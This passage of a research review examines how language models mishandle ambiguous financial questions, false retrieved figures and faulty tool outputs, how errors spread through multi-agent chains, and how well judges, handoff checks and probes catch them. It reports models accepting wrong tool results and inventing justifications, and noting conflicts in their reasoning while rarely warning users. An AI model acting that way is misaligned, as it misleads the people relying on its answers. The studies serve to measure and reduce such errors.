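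Yadav and colleagues then asked an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, to assess the 162 answers based on single records. These included 61 acceptable answers and 96 wrong ones, 44 of which were mislabels. The researchers varied whether the judge was told what the user had meant and whether it was shown the data. In some conditions, it was also given a dictionary explaining what each field measured. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol.

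| Knew the intended reading | Material shown | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Question and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

When the judge saw the data without the dictionary, it identified barely more mislabels and passed more than twice as many wrong answers, probably because the figures in those answers matched the record. The researchers noticed this increase only afterward, and it wasn't statistically significant across questions. With the dictionary, the judge identified 40 of the 44 mislabels and passed no wrong answers, but it also rejected 38% of the acceptable ones. A smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, went from identifying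 3 mislabels to identifying 24.

In real use, a judge isn't given the reading the user intended. Without that information, GPT-6.1 Sol still identified 40 mislabels when it had the dictionary, but it passed 42 of the 52 silent readings of vague questions. Its instructions were to check whether the response answered the question as asked, and a silent reading does. A judge might catch more of them if instructed to require that every answer state its interpretation, but Yadav and colleagues didn't test this.

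### Checking the data before answering

The researchers also tried to prevent the errors by prompting gpt-oss-20b to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before answering. With single records, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53.

Most of the improvement came from asking the user for more information. With the check, the number of cases in which the model asked a question rose from one to 33 of 53, while the number of plainly correct answers fell from 11 to zero. The model also asked an unnecessary question in 21 of 53 cases with fully labeled data. The check produced an appropriate response in 29 of the 53 single-record cases, but a system that always asked would have done so in 41. The researchers estimate that the check is the best choice only if an unnecessary question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer.

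### How far the numbers can be trusted

Many of the fund figures in the first experiment were illustrative, and its three original models are older. An AI model coded the answers, and a person with financial training who was not an author checked 50 of them. The two agreed closely on which answers were wrong, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). AI coders disagreed more about whether an error was a mislabel or a silent reading, so the total of 96 is more reliable than the breakdown. The total may still be somewhat high, because the coding rules counted an answer as wrong if it correctly said what the figure measured but didn't mention the alternative.

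The experiments created the conditions for the error, so the rate of 96 in 126 applies only when a tool has already returned one unclear record with the wrong quantity. Yadav and colleagues didn't measure how often real tools do this or how often real users leave out the details that matter, so their results show how frame collapse happens but not how common it is.

### Similar failures in company filings and databases

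*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test built from US and Chinese company filings. Each of its 173 questions has two correct answers, one for a "default" and one for an "intended" reading. For example, Meta's 2023 operating income was $46.75bn for the whole company but $62.87bn for its Family of Apps segment. Workday's operating income grew 126.8% under standard accounting rules and 26% on an adjusted basis.

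When the researchers supplied the intended reading and a passage containing both figures, five models answered 90% to 95% of the questions correctly. When the models had to ask yes-or-no questions to find the intended reading, the best scored 28.9%. In a 50-question pilot, the best newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 44%. People with financial training also found the task hard, scoring 30% with one yes-or-no question each. Many of the failures did not involve a confident wrong number. GPT-4o, for instance, often kept asking for details that the simulated user had already given.

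The clearest evidence that models choose a reading without saying so comes from the version in which GPT-4o had the documents but could not ask for clarification. It gave the default answer to 37.0% of questions and the intended answer to 12.1%, so a benchmark that stored only the default answers would have about tripled the model's score. That ratio depends on which reading counts as the default, which is sometimes debatable. In the Meta example, Wang and colleagues treat the segment's income as the default, but many readers would probably assume the question meant the whole company's.

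The problem also arises when a model calculates a figure from a database. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of two films that each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. A request for the average rental price per day has two reasonable answers. Averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

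Xu and colleagues tested four models on 204 such requests. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and give other possible interpretations. On requests where a model could compute both answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. But in the mutual fund tests, the strongest models nearly always mentioned the alternatives when the data listed them. Models may therefore be much better at reporting alternatives they can see than ones they would have to think of.

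Retrieved passages may also make models less likely to ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most of the models could often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and less often when they had retrieved passages.

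In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary conditions, such as the accounting standard, from exam-style finance questions and reported that general models tended to guess. But the models' scores are hard to interpret because several models did better on the incomplete questions than on the originals.

### Incomplete questions in practice

Real users leave out important details. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent over two weeks. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions (87%), the final question contained information missing from the first. The sample included only conversations in which the researcher had reworded a question after seeing an answer, so 87% is not an estimate of how often questions in general are incomplete.

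Wen and colleagues also gave three research agents benchmark questions with details removed. The agents' answers met the original need less well, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

An incomplete question can also make the search less precise, before the model sees any figures. Choi and colleagues found that the precision of their best search method rose from 25.7 to 33.9 out of 100 when financial experts rewrote 500 of the terse questions in *FinDER* to spell out specialized terms.

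## How one wrong figure spreads through a calculation and a report

A model that accepts a false or mismatched figure usually calculates with it, and the result can be much further from the truth than the figure was. In the revenue example, a figure that is 10% too high more than triples the calculated growth rate. The wrong rate may then go into a longer report, or into the next answer in a conversation, where readers no longer see the figure it came from.

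### How the error grows

Call the earlier revenue E and the later revenue L. The growth rate is g = L/E − 1, so L/E equals 1 + g. If L is too high by a fraction e, the model calculates

(1 + e)L/E − 1 = (1 + e)(1 + g) − 1 = g + e(1 + g)

The growth rate is therefore too high by e(1 + g). With e = 0.10 and g = 0.05, the error is 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points, so a true growth rate of 5.0% is calculated as 15.5%.

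The error in the calculated growth rate, in percentage points, depends little on the true rate, so it matters most when revenue has hardly changed. If the later revenue figure is 10% too high, growth of 50% becomes 65%, which is still fast growth, but a fall of 5% becomes a rise of 4.5%.

If the earlier figure is the wrong one, the growth rate changes by −e(1 + g)/(1 + e). The misaligned base of $3.60bn is 10% below the correct $4.00bn, so e is −0.10. This makes the rate 11.7 percentage points too high, which gives the 16.7% in the example.

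For a difference, L − E, an error in L adds eL to the result. As a share of the true difference, the error is

e × L/(L − E)

Revenue of $4.20bn is 21 times the increase of $0.20bn, so a 10% error in revenue becomes a 210% error in the increase. The growth rate is this increase divided by a correct base, so it has the same relative error.

Ratios of two separate quantities are much less sensitive. If the denominator is too high by a fraction e, the ratio is too low by e/(1 + e), or 9.1% for a 10% error. If the company made an operating profit of $0.63bn in 2024, its true margin was 15.0%, and the false revenue figure gives a margin of 13.6%.

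A calculation can also use the same figure twice. An analyst who projects 2025 revenue by assuming that growth continues at the same rate multiplies L by L/E. This squares the error in L, so the projection is off by a factor of (1 + e)², or 1.21 when e is 0.1.

| Quantity | Correct | With the false $4.62bn | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 revenue | $4.20bn | $4.62bn | +10% |
| Increase over 2023 | $0.20bn | $0.62bn | +210% |
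| Growth rate | 5.0% | 15.5% | +210% |
| Operating margin | 15.0% | 13.6% | −9.1% |
| Projected 2025 revenue | $4.41bn | $5.34bn | +21% |

Some errors cancel out in one result but not in another. If a model reads both revenues in thousands instead of millions, the growth rate is still right, but the absolute increase is a thousand times too small. Wrong scales and units were the most common confident errors in *Show Your Work*, and many of them would not change a growth rate as long as both operands came from the same table.

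Correct arithmetic makes the wrong result harder to question. Anyone who divides 0.62 by 4.00 again will still get 15.5%. The revenue of $4.62bn, the increase of $620 million and the growth of 15.5% also agree with one another. If the original page also mentioned growth of 5%, a summary that replaces it with the calculated 15.5% removes the contradiction.

### Planted errors in written reasoning

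Models often write out their working before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong number. To test whether they notice, researchers have changed a number in a partly finished solution and let the model complete it.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in solutions to math word problems that the models had originally solved correctly. As in *ClashEval*, small errors did more harm than large ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 79% of cases when a number was too high by 1, and in 98% when it was too high by 101. Llama 3 70B recovered from 32% of the small errors and 79% of the large ones.

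The position of the error mattered even more. GPT-4 recovered in 95% of cases when the changed number had appeared correctly earlier in the text, in 79% when it was the result of a new calculation, and in only 26% when the wrong result had already appeared twice. In one problem, Carmen has $100 and Samantha has $25 more. The altered solution gave Samantha $123 instead of $125, then used $123 to work out a third girl's money.

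A model can reach the right final answer without correcting its working. Claude 3 Opus recovered from 68% of the small errors on GSM8K, but it pointed out the error or visibly reworked it in less than 3% of all cases. In the rest of its recoveries, the wrong number stayed in the written solution above a correct answer. Another program that took its figures from that working would copy the error.

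Newer models handle planted errors better. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions, using 100 problems for each kind of change to the steps. An incorrect result in one equation lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%. Another test used a mathematically valid step that switched units, for example from minutes to seconds.

| Model | Points lost after a math error | Points lost after a change of units |
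|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 20 |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 2 |

An error in one step can carry through to the final answer. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. The planted step was 42 + 14 = 54, although the correct sum is 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 without commenting on the sum and answered 27 instead of 28. On a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the planted error a typo and recalculated.

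With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points between the larger models could be due to chance. The unit results are also uncertain because some questions didn't say which unit to answer in. But GPT-4o mini made a clear mistake on one question that asked for minutes. It answered 9,600, the number of seconds, instead of 160.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also kept the correct equation and added a false one, with a note that the problem's author believed it. This lowered scores by only 2.8 points on average. The false values were often absurd, such as a negative volume of water, but the result fits the earlier finding that models recover best when the right number is still in the text.

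A false figure from a search is harder to recover from than any of these errors. The word problems contain everything a model needs to redo a step, but recalculating can't correct $4.62bn to $4.20bn. The best models' near-perfect scores therefore show that they check arithmetic, which wouldn't fix a false figure from a search.

### Wrong numbers from tools

When a model uses a tool for arithmetic, it tends to accept the result. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave five models a calculator that returned wrong results for simple equations. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85.3% without a tool to 22.7% with the faulty calculator, and GPT-4's fell from 89.7% to 76.0%. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it.

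*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 14 newer models, using search results as well as calculations. When a search returned a plausible false answer, the models used it in 68.0% of cases on average. They used it in 56.4% of cases even when they had answered the question correctly without the tool. In a smaller test of 90 questions, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, accepted about half of the false answers.

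For calculations, the researchers changed the tool's output by 1% to 100% and reversed its sign in half the problems. The models reported the wrong result in 35.5% of cases, ranging from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 mini could solve 93% of the problems without help, but it replaced a correct answer with the tool's wrong one about half the time. When the sign stayed the same, the models on average accepted roughly half of the wrong results, even on problems they could solve.

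Six models accepted 40.2% of wrong calculation results from a code tool, but only 3.8% when the same output appeared in the prompt as context, probably because they then redid the sums themselves. They accepted false search answers more often as context (82.7%) than from a tool (75.4%). A model can't recompute an unfamiliar fact as it can a sum, so it has to rely on a source.

Yang and colleagues also tested lookup and calculation together. Six models had to look up a literary fact, use it to find a value in a table and then calculate with that value. When the returned fact and calculation were both correct, the models solved more than 98% of the problems. When both were false, accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 26.2%, depending on whether the fact came from a web search or from another model's summary.

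The models accepted each kind of false return in 49% to 63% of cases. If resisting one were independent of resisting the other, they would have resisted both in about 18% to 23% of cases, close to the measured accuracy. So in this test, a second unreliable step added its own errors to those of the first. The researchers always corrupted both steps together, so the results don't directly show what a false fact does when the calculator works.

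A model may pass on a wrong number even when its reasoning notes a problem with it. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, noted some conflict in 88% to 96% of the cases where they reported a wrong calculation, and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that used a false return warned the user. Any conflict that appears only in the reasoning is lost if the next program in a chain receives just the answer.

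### The hallucination snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong figures through a chain of four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A Researcher extracted figures from a company's filings, and an Analyst used them to calculate changes and ratios. A Writer turned the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, which a Reviewer checked for consistency. Each later agent received only the text from the one before it and had no access to the filings.

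The experiment used 140 questions with numerical answers from the 150 public ones in *FinanceBench*. After the Researcher finished, the experimenters altered two or three figures per question in its output, 346 in total. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Altering the figures after the first agent's step simulates a bad retrieval. The Analyst receives a wrong number it can't look up, much as it would if the Researcher had read the wrong page. But the altered figures sat among correct ones that could contradict them, whereas a page from the wrong year would supply a whole set of figures that agree with one another. Real retrieval errors may therefore be harder to notice.

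Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which the Researcher gives as $71.2bn instead of $63.1bn. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report as well reasoned. An 8.3% rise to $71.2bn implies that the previous year's cost was $65.7bn, so the true figure would mean a fall of 4.0%.

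An LLM judge and a program then checked each agent's output for the altered figures. The judge, GPT-4o, had to find suspicious claims without access to the right answers, while the program compared the numbers with correct reference values.

| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Comparison with correct values | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
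| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's largest drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into changes and ratios. The Reviewer made little difference, probably because it mostly edited text that already contained the error. Both checkers missed 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7%) in the final output.

Part of this decline may simply be due to later agents leaving out some of the altered figures, since a checker can't flag a figure that is no longer there. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92.2% of the altered figures remained after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% at the end. Singh and Pawar don't report this count for the run in the table, which used GPT-4o mini, so it isn't clear how much of the judge's drop from 72.0% to 50.9% comes from errors that were harder to see. They also don't report how often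 the judge flagged correct figures.

A wrong figure can still affect a report after the figure itself is removed. The counts of surviving errors appear to rely on finding the altered number in the text, so a report that dropped "$4.62bn" but kept "revenue grew 15.5%" could be counted as error-free, even though the growth rate contains the larger error.

### Why dollar amounts are harder to catch

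Singh and Pawar also asked four other models to find the altered figures in the Researcher's output, where the numbers were still in their original form.

| Model | Dollar amounts (270) | Other large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% |

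Every model caught more of the wrong percentages than of the wrong dollar amounts. The alterations differed in size, which probably explains much of the gap. Moving a 10% margin by 3 to 12 points changes it by 30% to 120% of its value, while no dollar amount changed by more than 40%. A reader can also often recalculate a percentage from the amounts beside it.

Singh and Pawar did not test dollar errors below 15%. The error in the revenue example is smaller than that, so models would probably catch it less often than the table suggests.

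### Checks at every handoff

The next experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared checks at different points. In one version, a program checked the numbers against correct values only after the Reviewer had finished. In another, it checked them at each of the three handoffs between agents and added a note on what the next agent should correct.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
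|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment can't fully support this, because the final check could only detect errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. It therefore couldn't lower the share of altered figures, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably chance. A final check that could block a report or send it back might do much better, since a similar program in the earlier experiment caught 67.1% of the altered figures in the Reviewer's output.

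Early checks have an advantage because a program can match a raw figure to its source more easily than it can match a ratio or a sentence. The program flagged 75.4% of the altered figures after the Researcher, 51.7% after the Analyst, and 10.7% after the Writer, though earlier corrections had removed some of the figures before the later checks.

Gaps in the reports partly explain the lower quality score. The handoff checks flagged 266 altered figures, and in 87 of these cases the false value disappeared but the next agent didn't put in the right one. The scoring model judged only internal consistency and had no correct figures to compare with, so it rewarded a smooth report built on a false number. The size of the drop is uncertain, because reports with a final check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though that check couldn't change them. Chance differences between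 runs are therefore about as large as the 0.23-point drop from no check to handoff checks.

All these checks had access to the correct values, which a real system may lack. The 16.2% result is therefore little evidence of what early checks can achieve in a system that can only compare its report with the page its search returned.

### Do the checks' failures multiply?

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of escaping the next check depends only on its current form and not on what happened before. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the altered figures, in order. Multiplying these rates gives the predicted share that survives:

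0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar put the gap down to numbers that agents had rounded or written in another format.

The paper's own results point to a larger problem, which is that the three checks tend to miss the same altered figures. If they missed figures independently, so that their miss rates could be multiplied, at least one check would have caught 89.4% of the altered figures. Together they caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the check after the Researcher caught alone. That check missed 85 figures, and the two later ones found only five of them, compared with the 48 or so that multiplying the rates would have predicted.

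The checks therefore mostly missed the same cases, which makes sense because they were three copies of one program. If the program can't match "71200" in a table of millions with "$71.2bn" in a reference, it will probably fail again at the next handoff. A figure missed by one check is much more likely than the average figure to be missed by another. A Markov process rules out this dependence, so Singh and Pawar's prediction that survival would fall to 8% to 12% in a chain of six agents is unreliable.

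The checks missed 23.1% of the altered figures, and without checks 60.7% remained in the final report. Multiplying these rates gives a rough alternative estimate of 14.0%, which is closer to the measured 16.2% than 10.6% is. The estimate assumes that missed figures drop out as often as others do, and that agents remove every figure that a check flags.

### Other workflows

Real systems don't always pass work along a single line, and an agent can reduce an error as well as repeat it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, modelled this by running each workflow with and without a planted error and measuring how far each agent's input and output changed. In a simplified form, an agent whose input is off by x produces an output that is off by

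y = m × x

An agent dampens errors if its m is below 1 and amplifies them if its m is above 1. The values of m multiply along a chain, and contributions add up when an agent combines messages from several others. The full model tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and departures from the source.

Across three Qwen models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean they ranked the test conditions in exactly the right order. Predicting the effects directly, without the workflow, gave 0.47. The tests used general knowledge and reasoning questions, and a language model scored the changes in the text. Such a scorer may rate replacing 5.0% with 15.5% as a small edit, so the method would need testing on financial calculations.

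Errors that agents make on their own can also go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to their origin and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. In one set of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps, while information that an agent had misread or misapplied surfaced after 8.5. This difference is tentative because only ten runs had an error of the misread kind. A misread figure may last longer because an agent that looks for its source will find a real document.

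## Why the wrong answer comes out confident

A wrong growth rate does less harm if it comes with a warning, but the tests with faulty tools showed that answers built on a wrong figure rarely include one. The confidence scores that developers use often miss these errors too, partly because a figure in the prompt makes the model's answers more consistent whether or not the figure is true.

Confidence can mean three things. The first is how the answer is worded. A model may state 15.5% flatly, hedge, decline to answer, or report a confidence level if the prompt asks for one. The second is token probability, the probability the model gave to the words and digits it wrote. The third is agreement between repeated samples, which researchers call self-consistency. Sampling is partly random, so a model that gives more than one answer substantial probability may answer 15.5% in one sample and 5.0%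 in the next.

These measures don't always match. If a model replies eight times out of eight that the filing lacks the figure, its answers are completely consistent, but they express no confidence in any number.

### How a figure in the prompt raises all three

Developers who sample an answer several times usually keep the same passages in the prompt. Suppose the company's revenue is $4.20bn, but the prompt gives it as $4.62bn and the model copies the prompt's figure correctly 98% of the time. If developers take eight samples, the probability that all eight contain $4.62bn is 0.98⁸, or 85%. The probability of eight matching answers would be the same if the prompt gave the correct figure. Agreement among the samples is therefore evidence that the model copies the prompt consistently, but not that the figure is true.

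Searching again for each sample helps only if the search returns something different. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the probability of an answer as a sum over the sets of passages, c, that a search might return:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, c) × p(c | question)

If the search returns almost the same passages every time, one term makes up nearly the whole sum, and drawing more samples only repeats the model's reading of those passages. One question was which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The answer is Seti I, but the search found material on Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five sampled answers were Ramesses II.

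Julka tested GPT-4o-mini on six sets of questions, sampling five answers to each question. With an ordinary embedding search, 59% of the wrong answers showed no disagreement among the samples. The share was 42% with a search through a knowledge graph, a network of facts extracted from the documents. On one set, 68% of the errors from the embedding search still showed no disagreement after 20 samples. Bad retrieval doesn't explain all of these cases, since a model can also repeat a mistake from memory, and samples easily agree on the yes-or-no answers in one of the sets.

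Copying from the prompt also tends to raise token probability, as *ClashEval* showed. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) traced part of this effect to induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same sequence earlier in the text. When they disabled five of these heads, answers that models had correctly drawn from a passage became less probable, and the models' predictions more uncertain, than when they disabled five random heads. The same heads also activate neurons that raise uncertainty, so copied answers don't always score as certain. The experiment covered only correct answers, but the copying mechanism doesn't depend on whether the copied text is true.

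*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) varied the documents in the prompt and measured both the token probabilities of sampled answers and how well those answers agreed with each other. The table shows results for two older 7-billion-parameter models on PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Token uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of the sampled answers' probabilities, and disagreement is 0 when all ten samples mean the same thing.

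| Documents in the prompt | Llama 2: token uncertainty | Llama 2: disagreement | Mistral: token uncertainty | Mistral: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Found by BM25 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Correct | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Even irrelevant documents lowered every score. Mistral's samples agreed with each other almost as much when it was given an irrelevant document as when it was given the correct one, perhaps because it often responded that the document didn't contain the answer.

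Disagreement also fell when retrieval made the answer wrong. On questions that Llama 2 answered correctly alone but wrongly with BM25's passages, it dropped from 0.32 to 0.13. Llama 2's correct answers with retrieval scored about 0.05, so disagreement still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. But a developer who flagged only answers above 0.3, a threshold based on answers without documents, would miss most of these errors.

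The effect on token probability is less uniform when a model already knows the answer. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three larger models on questions they could answer with or without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the answers' probability in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the average probability fell in four others.

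The confidence of a model's wording follows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In a test with 30 questions, *I Don't Know* (2026) found that a GPT-based system answered confidently 22 times with relevant passages and 19 times with incomplete ones. With irrelevant passages, four versions of the system expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 answers. A passage that seems relevant apparently removes most of the hedging, even if it lacks part of the answer.

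Models can also be confidently wrong without any documents. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that models repeatedly answered correctly, then added harmless text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, which made the models get some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of those errors scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, depending on the model and how certainty was measured.

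### Unanimous errors in financial reports

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often models repeatedly give the same wrong financial figure. It tested three open models on about 6,100 questions from *FinQA* and 1,138 from *TAT-QA*, prompting them to reason step by step and finish with a number.

The model first answered by always choosing the most probable token, then answered eight more times with some randomness. Wang called the first answer confident if all eight samples matched it. A program accepted answers within 2% of the correct one. It also accepted answers off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, mainly to allow for percentages written as decimals, but never answers with the wrong sign.

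| Model on *FinQA* | Unanimous, right | Unanimous, wrong | Not unanimous, right | Not unanimous, wrong | Errors among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 15% |

Unanimous answers were right 77% to 85% of the time, compared with 35% to 46% for the others. But unanimous answers still made up 62% of Qwen's errors, 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's. A system that flagged only disagreement would therefore miss most of Qwen's errors, even though Qwen was the most accurate of the three models. On *TAT-QA*, where all three were more accurate, 4% to 7% of answers were unanimous and wrong.

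A program also sorted the *FinQA* errors by comparing each model's written working with the expert's solution. The ranges below cover the three models' unanimous errors.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of unanimous errors |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | All the right operands appear, but the result is wrong | 38–53% |
| Selection | At least one right operand is missing from the working | 27–38% |
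| Sign | The size is right but the sign is wrong | 11–12% |
| Refusal | The model says the filing lacks the figure | 4–10% |
| Scale | The answer is off by a power of ten that the grader doesn't accept | 3–4% |

Calculating growth from $3.60bn instead of $4.00bn would usually count as a selection error. But if the model listed all three years' revenues and then divided by the wrong one, the program would classify it as a computation error. The share of selection errors therefore probably understates how often models calculated with the wrong figure. The program also couldn't distinguish a wrong year from a wrong measure.

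### Reading the model's internal activity

Some confidence signals are easy to collect. A developer can read the token probabilities, or show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability of "True". Among unanimous answers, these signals did only slightly better than chance, so Wang tried to detect errors from the model's internal vectors instead.

The method uses a linear probe, a small classifier separate from the language model. Wang took the vectors for the answer's tokens from a layer two thirds of the way through the network and averaged them. This gives a single vector h of roughly 4,000 numbers, which the probe turns into a score:

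score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that correct answers get high scores and wrong ones get low scores. The language model doesn't change. Wang tested each probe only on filings outside its training data.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. These are the results for unanimous answers on *FinQA*:

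| Model | Best output signal | All output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |

The probes did clearly better than the output signals, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for them. In a pilot of 800 questions, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights still reached 0.625 over all answers, presumably because features of the text correlate with how hard a question is. The probe applied to the prompt, before the model began its answer, did nearly as well as the one applied to the answer. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question rather than a particular mistake.

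The probe's advantage was largest for computation and sign errors. For selection errors, which most resemble using a misaligned figure, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for the combined output signals.

A probe trained on one dataset also worked poorly on the other. Its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was moved between *FinQA* and *TAT-QA*, in either direction, and usually ended up below that of the output signals. Each model made only 44 to 74 unanimous errors on *TAT-QA*, too few to show clearly that even a probe trained on that dataset beat the output signals there. A company would have to collect marked answers and train a new probe for each kind of task.

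Where suitable training data exists, the probe can help decide which answers a person should check. In 1,000 *FinQA* answers from Qwen, about 301 would be wrong. A reviewer who checked the 200 answers with the lowest probe scores would find about 135 of those errors, compared with 111 using the model's own true-or-false assessment and 60 at random. The gain over self-assessment was larger for Gemma (44% of errors found instead of 32%) and small for Llama (38% instead of 36%). The method needs access to a model's internal values, which rules out most commercial models. Wang tested no model above 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode.

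The study's main limitation for false figures is that every prompt contained the right filing, so it measures how models misread a correct document full of distracting numbers. It doesn't test whether they rely on a false one. If the filing wrongly gave revenue as $4.62bn, a model could copy the figure and calculate 15.5% without making any of the mistakes the probe learned to detect. The probe would probably score that answer as correct.

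### Stated confidence under bad retrieval

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied false documents more directly. They had four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters state their confidence from 0% to 100% and compared it with their accuracy. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap in each:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

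Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m. A model that always reports 90% confidence but is right half the time has an error of 0.40. With passages from real Wikipedia searches, the models' average errors over four question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. Adding two passages that supported a false answer raised the calibration error by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same even though the passages now contradicted one another. Adding irrelevant passages, or related ones without the answer, raised both models' stated confidence. A false figure retrieved on its own would give a model even less cause to lower its confidence, because no correct passage would contradict it.

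The kind of tool also matters. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training to use one. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
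| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |

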